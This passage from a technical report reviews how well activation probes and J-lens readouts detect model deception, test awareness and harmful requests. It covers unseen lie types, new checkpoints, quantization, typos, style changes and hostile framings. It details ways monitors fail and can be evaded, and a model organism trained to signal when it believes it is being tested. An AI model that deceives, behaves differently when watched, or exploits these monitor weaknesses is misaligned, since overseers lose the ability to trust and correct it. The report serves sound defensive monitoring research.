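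An invented example shows how all these results could occur in the same model. Suppose every lie raises the first number in an activation by 1. Lies of kind A also raise the second number by 3, and lies of kind B raise the third by 3. A probe whose weights are the average difference between lies and honest answers would get weights of (1, 3, 0) from training on A. A lie of kind A would then score 1 + 9 = 10 points higher than an honest answer, but a lie of kind B would score only 1 point higher, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. If lies of kind B also lowered the second number by 1, they would score 2 points lower than honest answers, so the probe would rank them as more honest than the honest answers.

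Training on both of the original kinds of lie changes the weights to (1, 1.5, 1.5). Both kinds then score 5.5, but most of each score comes from a number specific to that kind. A third kind, which raises the first number by 1 and some fourth number by 3, would score only 1. Testing whether the probe has found the shared signal therefore requires a kind of lie missing from the training data, even if the probe does well on every kind it was trained on.

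If different kinds of concept or behaviour share a strong signal, training a probe on more of them should eventually lead it to that signal. This is the hope behind collections such as the 28 kinds of transcript in *Telling FIBS*. If they don't, more data adds coverage one kind at a time. A developer can test a monitor without knowing whether a shared signal exists, but the answer determines how strongly a good result on familiar kinds supports expecting one on new kinds.

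### An easier target

Probes transfer much better between kinds of arithmetic error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. They used five kinds of error: adding one, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and using 100 − *p* in place of a percentage *p*. They trained a probe on four kinds and tested it on the fifth. They did this for four small models, running one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

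The lowest AUROC across the 25 tests was 0.916, for off-by-one errors on Llama-3.2-3B. For wrong units and extra factors of ten, AUROC was 1.00 on every model. Goel and colleagues report AUROC at the best layer and did not fix a threshold in advance, so the results show that the ranking transfers but not what recall an operator would get.

One reason for the success is that in all five errors, the stated answer doesn't follow from the numbers before it. A model that can do the sum has the information it needs to detect this. Different kinds of deception don't share a check like this. A fabrication contradicts information the model has, but an answer that leaves something out can be entirely true, and whether it deceives depends on what the user needed to know.

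The labels are also cleaner than in deception research, where researchers usually have to infer them from an instruction or a judge's opinion. Goel and colleagues inserted each error themselves into an otherwise identical copy of a problem, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic or a template.

Some of the success may be superficial, however, because multiplying by ten or confusing minutes with hours produces conspicuously odd numbers. For one model, a probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where activations hold little beyond the identities of the tokens. The off-by-one errors are better evidence because the wrong number looks ordinary, and their scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.992.

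The probe predicted whether an inserted error would spoil the final answer only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, so an operator couldn't use its alarm to predict a wrong final answer. Data for this part of the test were limited, because in ordinary mode the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an inserted error.

### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

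It is hard to test whether a readout detects that a model has recognised a test, because nobody knows, for a given prompt, whether a model that doesn't mention a test has recognised one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal this recognition. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print the symbol § in their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep printing the symbol without mentioning tests in its reasoning.

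Whether the model prints the symbol depends strongly on what it is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model printed it in 5% of answers when the system prompt only identified it as a member of the fictional family. Adding that it was being evaluated raised this to 94%, and adding that it was not being evaluated lowered it to zero. Without such statements, the model mostly prints the symbol when a prompt looks like an exam question. The symbol appeared in almost every answer on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had written that the user might be testing it. The label therefore covers one kind of test awareness, recognising a test question, better than it covers suspicion of the user's motives.

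Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations, using readouts built on the original model. For the J-lens, they added up the probabilities of words on a list. One list, from Anthropic's work, contained only "fictional" and "simulation". The other contained many words about testing, such as "benchmark" and "graded", and they subtracted the score for a list of words about ordinary use, such as "customer" and "production". They also tested ten probes and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

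The table gives AUROC measured just before the model starts to reason. WildChat is a collection of real conversations, BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the other two contain prompts with cues that they are tests.

| Readout | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, two words | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| J-lens, longer lists | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
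| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The BBH column deserves little weight because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the longer lists, 0.562 for the oracle, 0.527 for the probe and 0.519 for the two words.

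Changing the word list made a large difference on the same activations. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged scenario, like the blackmail test in which Anthropic found such words, but they describe a multiple-choice question poorly. Writing a word list for a J-lens monitor therefore involves choosing a kind of concept, and the developer should test the list on kinds it wasn't written for.

These scores are also the best of many, because Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 J-lens readouts and 11 positions and chose the best using the same benchmarks. They also compared the probes with 12 directions unrelated to testing. At the position in the table, the 95th-percentile score among those directions had a median of 0.692 across the benchmarks, higher than the best real probe's score.

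The experiment used only one model organism, and retraining the model may have moved some of the signal. The model may also sometimes recognise a test without printing the symbol. Still, no readout did better than chance on Triggers, even though the cues were conspicuous and the model was trained to act on them, which should have made this a fairly easy case.

### Concepts that need several tokens

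A word list is also limited to concepts that the J-lens can show with a single token. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a model is asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and it has to represent a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but a reader can't tell from this whether the model is representing a black hole or black coffee. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't generally solve the problem, because an average doesn't preserve word order.

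Their extension, Concept Lens, first proposes phrases and then scores them. To propose phrases, it takes tokens from the J-lens ranking and has the model complete each one, with the original prompt as context. To score "black hole", it puts the phrase in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations over that unrelated sentence still carry a trace of the phrase. Subtracting the usual activation μ at each position *t* and taking a weighted average gives a direction for the phrase:

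*v*(phrase) = Σ α(*t*) · (*h*(*t*) − μ(*t*))

The weights α add up to 1. The method uses *J* to translate this direction to the layer being inspected, then scores the phrase by how closely its direction matches the activation there. It scores single tokens on the same scale, so "black hole" can be ranked against "black".

Gong and colleagues tested it on 2,400 questions with an unwritten intermediate step several tokens long, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one middle layer in 36.6% of cases, or 54.5% with R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to work better in early layers. The figure was 21.7% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of 38,400 phrases.

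Most misses happened because the method never generated the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers added the phrase by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. This is encouraging for monitoring a known target, since a developer could supply the phrase "prompt injection" directly. It helps less with a concept that nobody anticipated. The top-ten measure also gives no false-positive rate.

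The proposal step takes the prompt as input, so it could make a good guess from the text alone. Swapping the phrase directions is a better test of whether the model uses them. Replacing one middle step with another moved the matching answer into the top ten and the original answer out of it in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with less than 2% for random directions. Reading one position at all 52 fitted layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about four seconds, which is acceptable for an investigation but slow for live traffic.

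### Choosing what to leave out

What a developer should leave out of training depends on the claim they want to make for the monitor.

| Claim | Leave out of training |
|---|---|
| It catches lies on new topics | Whole topics, with lies and honest answers in the same prompt formats |
| It catches every form of lying on a stated list | No forms, but test each one separately on fresh examples |
| It catches forms of lying that are not on the list | Whole groups of related forms |
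| It catches lies that nobody asked for | All spontaneous lies |

The test in the third row leaves out a group of related forms because leaving out a single form can be too easy. In the study by Natarajan and colleagues, a probe trained on exaggeration gave nearly the same scores as one trained on evasion, so training on the first and testing on the second would reveal little. A developer can find such groups by training one probe per form and checking which probes' scores rise and fall together. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) got good results on unseen styles by training on varied ones, but those results don't show that a probe would detect a new kind of lie.

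The test for each kind of lie also needs similar cases that are harmless. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. For omission, a harmless case would be an answer that leaves out details the user doesn't need. Without such cases, a monitor could pass by flagging every answer from a spokesperson or every short answer.

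The developer should then report the result for each kind separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. The number of kinds tested also limits what the developer can claim, just as the number of harmless cases limits a claim about false positives. Suppose a monitor passes on every kind left out, and assume, generously, that these are a random sample of the kinds it will meet. With five kinds, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the monitor would fail on at most 45% of kinds. With 16 kinds, that limit falls to 17%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 kinds. Collecting thousands more transcripts of the same five kinds would not lower the limit.

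## Testing on other models, checkpoints and quantized copies

A monitor that catches every kind of lie in its tests may still have been tested on only one model. Operators often move to a new release, install a checkpoint with further training, or switch to a quantized copy because it needs less memory. Researchers who write that a readout "transfers" to another model may mean any of three things.

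Weight transfer, the most demanding claim, means that the same fitted numbers, such as a probe's weights *w* and constant *b*, work unchanged on the other model. Recipe transfer means that the same training data and fitting procedure produce a working readout when a developer refits it on the other model. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained their lie-detecting probes separately on each of nine models. Replication means that the same finding recurs, such as a swap from "spider" to "ant" changing the answer. A finding can replicate on a model that has no usable monitor, because replication involves no threshold or false-positive rate.

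### Why fitted weights rarely carry over

An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers. A probe trained on it has 3,584 weights, so it doesn't fit a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Even if the sizes match, the probe may fail, because training doesn't ensure that the number at a given position means the same thing in two models. Suppose two models have activations with only two numbers, and a lie raises the first number in one model and the second number in the other. A probe with weights (1, 0) would detect every lie in the first model and none in the second.

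An alignment map would have to supply the missing translation. To fit one, a developer runs both models on the same texts, records their activations *h*(A) and *h*(B), and finds the matrix *M* that makes *M h*(B) as close as possible to *h*(A). The old probe can then score the new model:

score = *w* · (*M h*(B)) + *b*

In the example, *M* swaps the two numbers. Fitting *M* takes no labels, but a map from 4,096 numbers to 3,584 has about 14.7 million entries. The fit also favours the directions in which activations vary most, so *M* could reproduce most of an activation and still lose the direction the probe uses. The developer therefore has to test the translated probe on labelled cases from the new model, and could often use those labels to train a new probe instead. Closely related models may be an exception, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite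 Rotation* reports successful transfer between base models and their distilled versions.

Another option is to look for a shared list of words, which can work for many models even though the J-lens matrix *J* belongs to only one. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose the 500 tokens whose probability of starting Llama-3-8B's answer differed most between harmful and harmless requests, then looked for the same tokens in other models. When a model split a token into several pieces, they used the first meaningful piece. When two tokens, such as "danger" and "dangerous", matched a single token in the new model, they scaled down the duplicates. These two corrections raised average accuracy across all 36 pairings of six models from 0.893 to 0.966.

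The method reads output probabilities, not activations, so its results are only indirect evidence about J-lens word lists. They also show that a method that works on one model can fail on another with the same vocabulary. Average accuracy was 0.94 on the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B but 0.68 on the base model, where the method caught none of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Only the tuned model had learned to use the relevant words in response to danger.

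### Counting danger words

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested the J-lens this way on six models, each at three levels of precision. They wrote a list of 170 words and word stems about danger and refusal, such as "illegal" and "cannot", in several languages. At the last position of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, they counted how many of the top 100 J-lens tokens at each layer were on the list, then added up the counts to get the prompt's score. Their main measure, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC of this score for separating 313 harmful requests from 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words.

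The full-precision models store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantizing rounds every weight, and the rounding errors shift the activations. For the table, a separate grading model judged which answers to the harmful requests were harmful.

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
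| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011 on any model. At 4 bits, SafetyAUC changed little except on Qwen3-1.7B, where it fell, and on the model with refusals removed, where it rose.

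The recipe works on more than one model, and it identified the model whose makers had removed its refusals. But SafetyAUC was almost the same for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and the version with extra safety training, even though the grader marked seven times as many of the safety-trained model's answers as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues partly blame the grader, because the safety-trained model tends to call the request illegal and then offer an alternative. A developer would have to read the answers to find out whether the grader or the model is at fault.

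Prosvirnin and colleagues also conclude that the readout can reveal damage before harmful answers become more common. Their results don't show this, because the share of harmful answers did not rise in any of the six 4-bit copies. The readout did change in some of them. Besides the fall on Qwen3-1.7B, they found that words about complying, such as "sure" and "step", shifted towards harmful requests in the 4-bit copies of all three ordinary Qwen models.

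The recovery in the model without refusals is also weaker than it looks. Quantizing lowered its average count of danger words from 18.5 to 15.2 on harmful requests and from 19.1 to 13.5 on harmless ones. The ranking improved even though danger words became rarer on both kinds of request. The grader marked nine fewer of the 313 answers as harmful, and the model still refused nothing.

The counts also matter because a monitor needs a threshold, and SafetyAUC does not use one. On Qwen3-4B, quantizing to 4 bits barely changed the ranking but lowered the average count of danger words on harmful requests from 442 to 364, so a monitor that kept its old threshold would raise fewer alarms. The counts differ more between models. On Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests average 525 danger words and harmless ones 99, so a developer might set the threshold halfway between, at 312. On Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests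 average only 220, which is below that threshold. Prosvirnin and colleagues therefore reject any universal cutoff and want developers to recheck the method on each new architecture.

They also refitted *J* for every model and every precision. Their results are therefore evidence that the fitting method transfers, but they don't show whether a lens fitted to the 16-bit model would work on its 4-bit copy. A developer who ships both versions could test this by running the 16-bit model's lens on the 4-bit copy before refitting it.

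### How much the lens itself varies

The confidence intervals in *Silent Alarm* account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation in fitting the lens. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, measured that variation on eight small models (four base models and their tuned versions). Mosafer fitted the lens to each model three to five times, changing only the random seed. The study used a similar word count, but with a different, English-only list. The table gives the average SafetyAUC and its standard deviation across fits.

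| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 ± 0.045 | 0.581 ± 0.109 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 ± 0.153 | 0.467 ± 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 ± 0.049 | 0.564 ± 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 ± 0.113 | 0.790 ± 0.018 |

Judged from a single fit, several of these models could look either fairly good at recognising danger or no better than chance. In early trials without fixed seeds, SafetyAUC on one checkpoint ranged from 0.479 to 0.828. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter pair shows a large difference between the base and tuned models, and that difference kept its direction in all 200 checks in which Mosafer scored the readouts with a random half of the word list. Across all eight models, halving the list changed individual scores by up to 0.37. Replacing the Wikipedia passages used to fit the lens with generic sentences lowered the smallest base model's average from 0.697 to 0.488.

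Some of this variation probably arises because Mosafer estimated each *J* from a few random directions per prompt instead of computing every entry, and used only the effect of a position on itself. A fuller calculation should vary less. The fits were much steadier on larger tuned models, averaging 0.954 ± 0.006 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.965 ± 0.007 on Gemma-2-9B. The tuned Gemma figure is close to the 0.975 in *Silent Alarm*, despite the different word list. The base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.582 ± 0.085.

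Small score differences between copies may therefore come from variation between lens fits. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered SafetyAUC on Qwen3-1.7B by 0.041. On Mosafer's Qwen3-1.7B, SafetyAUC had a standard deviation of 0.048 across refits of the lens. The drop may be real, but a developer would need to fit the lens several times at each precision to know. Among Mosafer's small models, 4-bit quantization lowered the score from 0.564 to 0.430 on the tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and raised it from 0.581 to 0.665 on the tuned SmolLM2-135M.

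### Models that reuse their layers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated Anthropic's J-lens experiments on two small looped transformers. Fortune reported that GPT-6 Astra also has a looped design. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has a core of four layers, which they ran 16 times. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, a model without loops on which Nanda's group had mixed results.

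The standard recipe, which aims a lens at the model's final output, showed mostly punctuation during Ouro's first three loops. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful concepts appeared from the second loop onwards. On Huginn, a lens could read only the one or two passes before the point it was aimed at. A developer who relied on the standard recipe could have concluded that the early passes contained nothing.

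With the new lenses, some of Anthropic's effects survived and others did not.

| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept the model is about to name; the new one enters its top five words | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swap the middle step of a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap changes several kinds of answer | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
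| Insert an unrelated concept; the model names it first | reported | none | 31% | none |

Huginn scored low on the middle two tests partly because it could answer only 25 of the 90 two-step questions even before anyone changed its activations. The two looped models are also about a tenth the size of Qwen3.6-27B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of looping from that of size or training.

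The third test covers countries, months, animals and numbers, with 48 trials of each. On Ouro, the swap changed the answer in 33 of the country trials, 24 of the animal trials and 16 of the month trials. It never changed the answer for numbers on either looped model, in any version of the test, and a developer who tested only countries would have missed this. Anthropic also found number words the hardest category. Similarity between the directions doesn't seem to explain the failure, because on Ouro the directions for months are slightly more alike than those for numbers (a cosine of 0.67, against 0.64) and month swaps sometimes worked. Wang and Reid kept only a total for Qwen, so it is unclear from their data whether numbers fail because of the looping.

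Looping also complicates the causal test. Swapping the concept in all of Ouro's last three loops changed 38% of answers, but swapping it in only the second loop changed 21%, because later loops worked out the original answer again from the prompt. Removing a single concept in the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, while removing ten directions there left only six correct. An investigator who removed only the single concept would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't using that loop's J-space.

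In the looped model Huginn, lenses that Wang and Reid fitted at different passes through the core were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991, so a developer could fit one lens and use it on the other passes. This works because the passes share weights, unlike two separately trained models.

### A replication on four small models

*JLence*, one developer's code repository, rebuilds the J-lens from its published description and tests it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The developer reports reproducing five of six findings. One of the five is a check that the code computes the lens correctly, and the developer describes another, about what the models "want" and "fear", as anecdotal.

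The remaining three are more informative. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind. The logit lens ranked "Paris" first six layers later. In the middle layers of the larger models, the J-lens also matched the model's eventual output better than the logit lens, though not on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together.

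As a control, the developer applied the same swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should not have changed. The answer stayed the same on Qwen2.5-7B, where the probability of "Beijing" remained near 0.005. But on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and on Gemma-2-9B, "Beijing" replaced "Berlin" with a probability of 0.72. In those two models, the swap seems to have replaced European countries in general, so its success on the France questions is weak evidence that the lens had isolated France.

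The developer could not reproduce one finding, that J-space matters more for reasoning than for routine tasks. Removing J-space directions from Gemma-2-9B lowered its multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6%, while removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Replacing Spanish with French in J-space also made the models continue a Spanish passage in French, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had kept writing in Spanish. The developer suggests that the effect needs a larger model, but also chose the directions with a simpler method than Anthropic's, so either could explain the failure.

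Nobody appears to have reviewed this work, and several results come from only a few prompts. It is some evidence that the lens can show an intermediate step in other model families, but it doesn't give developers a recall or false-positive rate. Its failed controls are a good reason to repeat such controls on each new model.

### How a monitor expires

A monitor can also fail on a later version of a model that keeps the same name. Further training changes the model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations, but a frozen probe still reads the old direction. The invented cat probe from the beginning of the report, with *w* = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −1, gave a text about cats a *p* of 0.72. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the same text produces (0.5, 0.3, 0.35). The score is then 1 − 0.3 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.05, and *p* is 0.51. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe no longer flags the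 text, even if the model represents cats as clearly as before.

What a developer should do next depends on what changed, and two cheap tests can usually tell.

| What training did | Old weights, new threshold | Refitted weights, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted all scores by about the same amount | works | works |
| Moved the concept to another direction | fails | works |
| Removed the signal the recipe relies on | fails | fails |

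Mosafer found a possible example of the last row. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B to prefer refusals raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 5% to 96%, but SafetyAUC fell from 0.728 to 0.541, close to chance. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same training raised refusals from 28% to 99% and SafetyAUC from 0.537 to 0.634. Each result comes from a single training run. In 200 checks that each used half the word list, SafetyAUC on the smaller model fell in only 105, about what chance would give. The safest reading is that the model's behaviour changed greatly and the readout tracked the change poorly.

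Wang and Reid provide some contrary evidence. They compared Ouro-2.6B with a version that its developers had trained further on about 8.3 million reasoning examples, refitting the lens to each. Most effects barely changed. One swap changed several kinds of answer in 35% of trials, down from 38%, and the model still named an inserted concept first 31% of the time. But the readout changed in two ways. Activations switched more abruptly between two blended concepts, and the language of a passage, which had been easier to read when the task required it, became fully readable even when it was irrelevant. A monitor triggered by the appearance of such a concept would start raising false alarms. Wang and Reid treat both changes as leads to investigate, since each rests on a single comparison.

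These comparisons all involve refitted lenses, so they probably understate how badly a frozen monitor would perform. They also compare models only before and after training, but a developer may use several checkpoints during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the company takes snapshots at various points in training and, unless stated otherwise, reports evaluations of the final one. Anthropic had already released an early version for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the card. A monitor validated only on the final snapshot would come too late for the first users of a model released this way.

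### A routine for each new checkpoint

A developer can reuse much of the original validation as long as the standard for passing stays the same. The following routine applies to a new model, a further-trained checkpoint or a quantized copy.

1. Freeze the claim, including the behaviour to catch, the highest acceptable false-positive rate and the lowest acceptable recall. Also freeze the prompts, any word list and the rule for choosing a layer. Split the prompts into a development set and a final test set.
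2. Run the new checkpoint on the prompts and label its answers again. It may comply with requests that the old one refused, so old labels for behaviour can be wrong.
3. Apply the old readout and the old threshold to the development set, to find out how much has changed.
4. If the monitor falls short, reset the threshold on fresh harmless cases from the new checkpoint. If it still falls short, refit the readout with the original recipe. For a J-lens, fit several and ignore differences smaller than the variation between fits.
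5. Freeze the result and run it once on the final test set, with each kind of behaviour reported separately. Run the text monitor on the same cases.
6. If anyone will use the readout to explain the model's reasoning, repeat the causal test and its controls.

The monitor should not be released unless testing shows that it reaches the required recall, at the permitted false-positive rate, on every kind of behaviour the claim covers. An estimate above the minimum isn't enough if the test is small. Suppose the claim requires 80% recall. Catching 45 of 50 harmful cases gives 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the monitor has not yet passed. Catching 180 of 200 gives the same 90% with an interval from about 85% to 93%, which is enough. The monitor also should not be released if the readout no longer adds anything to the text monitor, unless the readout is there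 to save computing time.

Prosvirnin and colleagues instead propose withholding the new checkpoint itself if its SafetyAUC has clearly fallen or compliance words have shifted too far towards harmful requests. This is a reasonable trigger for closer testing, and it takes only one run per prompt once the lens is ready. They stress that passing this test does not certify a model as safe. Passing is not enough to approve a monitor either, because SafetyAUC has no threshold.

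If the monitor fails on a new checkpoint, the operator can keep using the old one or add another safeguard to the new one, such as a model that reads every transcript. The operator can also lower the threshold until recall recovers, but only if the false-positive rate stays within the limit set in step 1.

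## Testing on reworded, longer and hostile prompts

Even on the intended model, a monitor can fail because users don't write like the people who prepared the test prompts. Some make typos, ask for answers in verse or continue a conversation for hours, and a few try to evade the monitor. A developer can test these variations in order of severity, starting with accidental ones.

### Typing errors

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how typos affect probes meant to detect malicious messages. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", the model interpreted this as France, but the activation at the end of the message pointed 44° away from its direction for the correctly typed question.

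They first replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The activation at the mistyped token rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length barely changed. Some rotation is unavoidable, because the model is reading a different token. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B all showed this pattern.

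In Llama's last layer, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final token's activation by 4.7°, while replacing the closing question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts differ by about 35°. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most vulnerable to errors near the end of the message.

David and colleagues trained a last-token probe on messages from 29 datasets, then added an average of 3.3 character errors to each test message. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold could not recover the lost recall, because the 85.4% was already measured at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages with the same errors. Most malicious messages kept almost the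 same score, but one in twenty dropped by about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network that read the same token made no difference, but reading more tokens did. The table shows the recall each probe lost, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate. Some of the designs come from Google's work on monitors for Gemini.

| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
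|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message worked best on light typing errors and worst on heavy ones, so a developer who tested only light errors would have picked the wrong probe for heavy ones. Averaging dilutes the effect of a few damaged tokens, but not of hundreds. The last two designs can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal.

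Two other remedies keep the last-token probe. Adding random errors to the training messages cut the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and reading the probe at the end of that passage, cut the loss to 0.6 points. This works because the errors are far from the token that the probe reads. The system then discards the passage, so the model answers the original message. The passage added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request, and between 71 and 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

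The fixed passage helped less on datasets that David and colleagues had left out of training. On the seven such datasets with both malicious and harmless messages, it raised average recall on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered recall by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 without the passage. Moving to an unfamiliar dataset lowered recall far more than the typos did. All the probe results come from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

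### Changes of style

Unlike a typing error, which changes a few tokens, an instruction to talk like a pirate changes the whole answer. Kumar tested how well deception probes handle such instructions on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data consisted of neutral pairs, in which a model answered the same question twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. On further neutral pairs, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

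Kumar then added one of eight styles to both instructions, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that it fell most on the largest model because that model follows style instructions most faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

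Training on varied styles appeared to fix this. Kumar added examples in four styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. Average AUROC was 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest. Sarcasm was the hardest style, at about 0.93 on both. Kumar concludes that narrow training data was the only cause of the earlier collapse.

The figures for the largest model don't support the word "entirely". For the second experiment, Kumar switched from layer 27 to layer 34, where the probe trained only on neutral pairs already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the improvement from 0.485, and the varied training data for about 0.06. The varied data may also have helped in choosing layer 34, since Kumar reselected the layer during the second round of training. A developer whose probe scores much worse on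 a new style should try other layers before collecting more data.

Even the improved probe may not detect lying. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers, depending on the model, contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. When Kumar scored these separately from the successful lies, the original probe detected both equally well, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 on the two models checked. The check for success was a crude search for the exact reference answer, so it counted one reply of "World War II" as a lie because the reference said "WWII". But a probe for successful lies should still have scored the two groups differently. The original probe had more likely learned to recognise that the model had been told to deceive. An operator could use such a probe to detect that instruction, but not to check whether a particular answer is false.

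### An unfamiliar framing

The same false claim can have very different effects depending on how a prompt introduces it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B, an Italian model, false versions of 25 facts, each framed in five ways. One framing is a question that assumes the falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four state the falsehood openly and then ask for the truth.

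When the model repeated a falsehood, the researchers checked whether the true answer was among the top ten words in the J-lens readout of the later layers. If it was, they called the prompt "suppressed", meaning the model represented the truth without saying it.

| Framing | Wrong answers, of 25 | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for granted | 18 | 18 |
| Appeal to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| Invented source | 3 | 1 |
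| False premise | 3 | 3 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 |

They then removed the J-lens direction for the false word from the model's activations. This corrected 11 of the 25 suppressed prompts and made three answers worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The difference is unlikely to be luck, so the false word's direction seems to help sustain the error.

The J-lens found suppressed knowledge on hostile prompts, and removing one direction restored it 44% of the time. But this evidence is narrow, since 18 of the 25 prompts with suppressed knowledge came from just one of the five framings. Davide and Collovà therefore limit their causal claim to falsehoods that a question takes for granted, rather than hostile prompts in general. They also note that they tested one checkpoint of one model, with a lens fitted on only 100 text sequences.

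Their 95% interval for the 44% runs from 27% to 63%. It is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 25 prompts were independent, when four of them concern the same fact, that the kidneys filter blood. In the framing comparison, the prompts that presupposed the falsehood also contained a question about something else, such as a city's population, so either change could explain why the model went along with the falsehood. A developer could separate the two effects by stating the falsehood openly and then asking the same unrelated question.

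### Longer conversations

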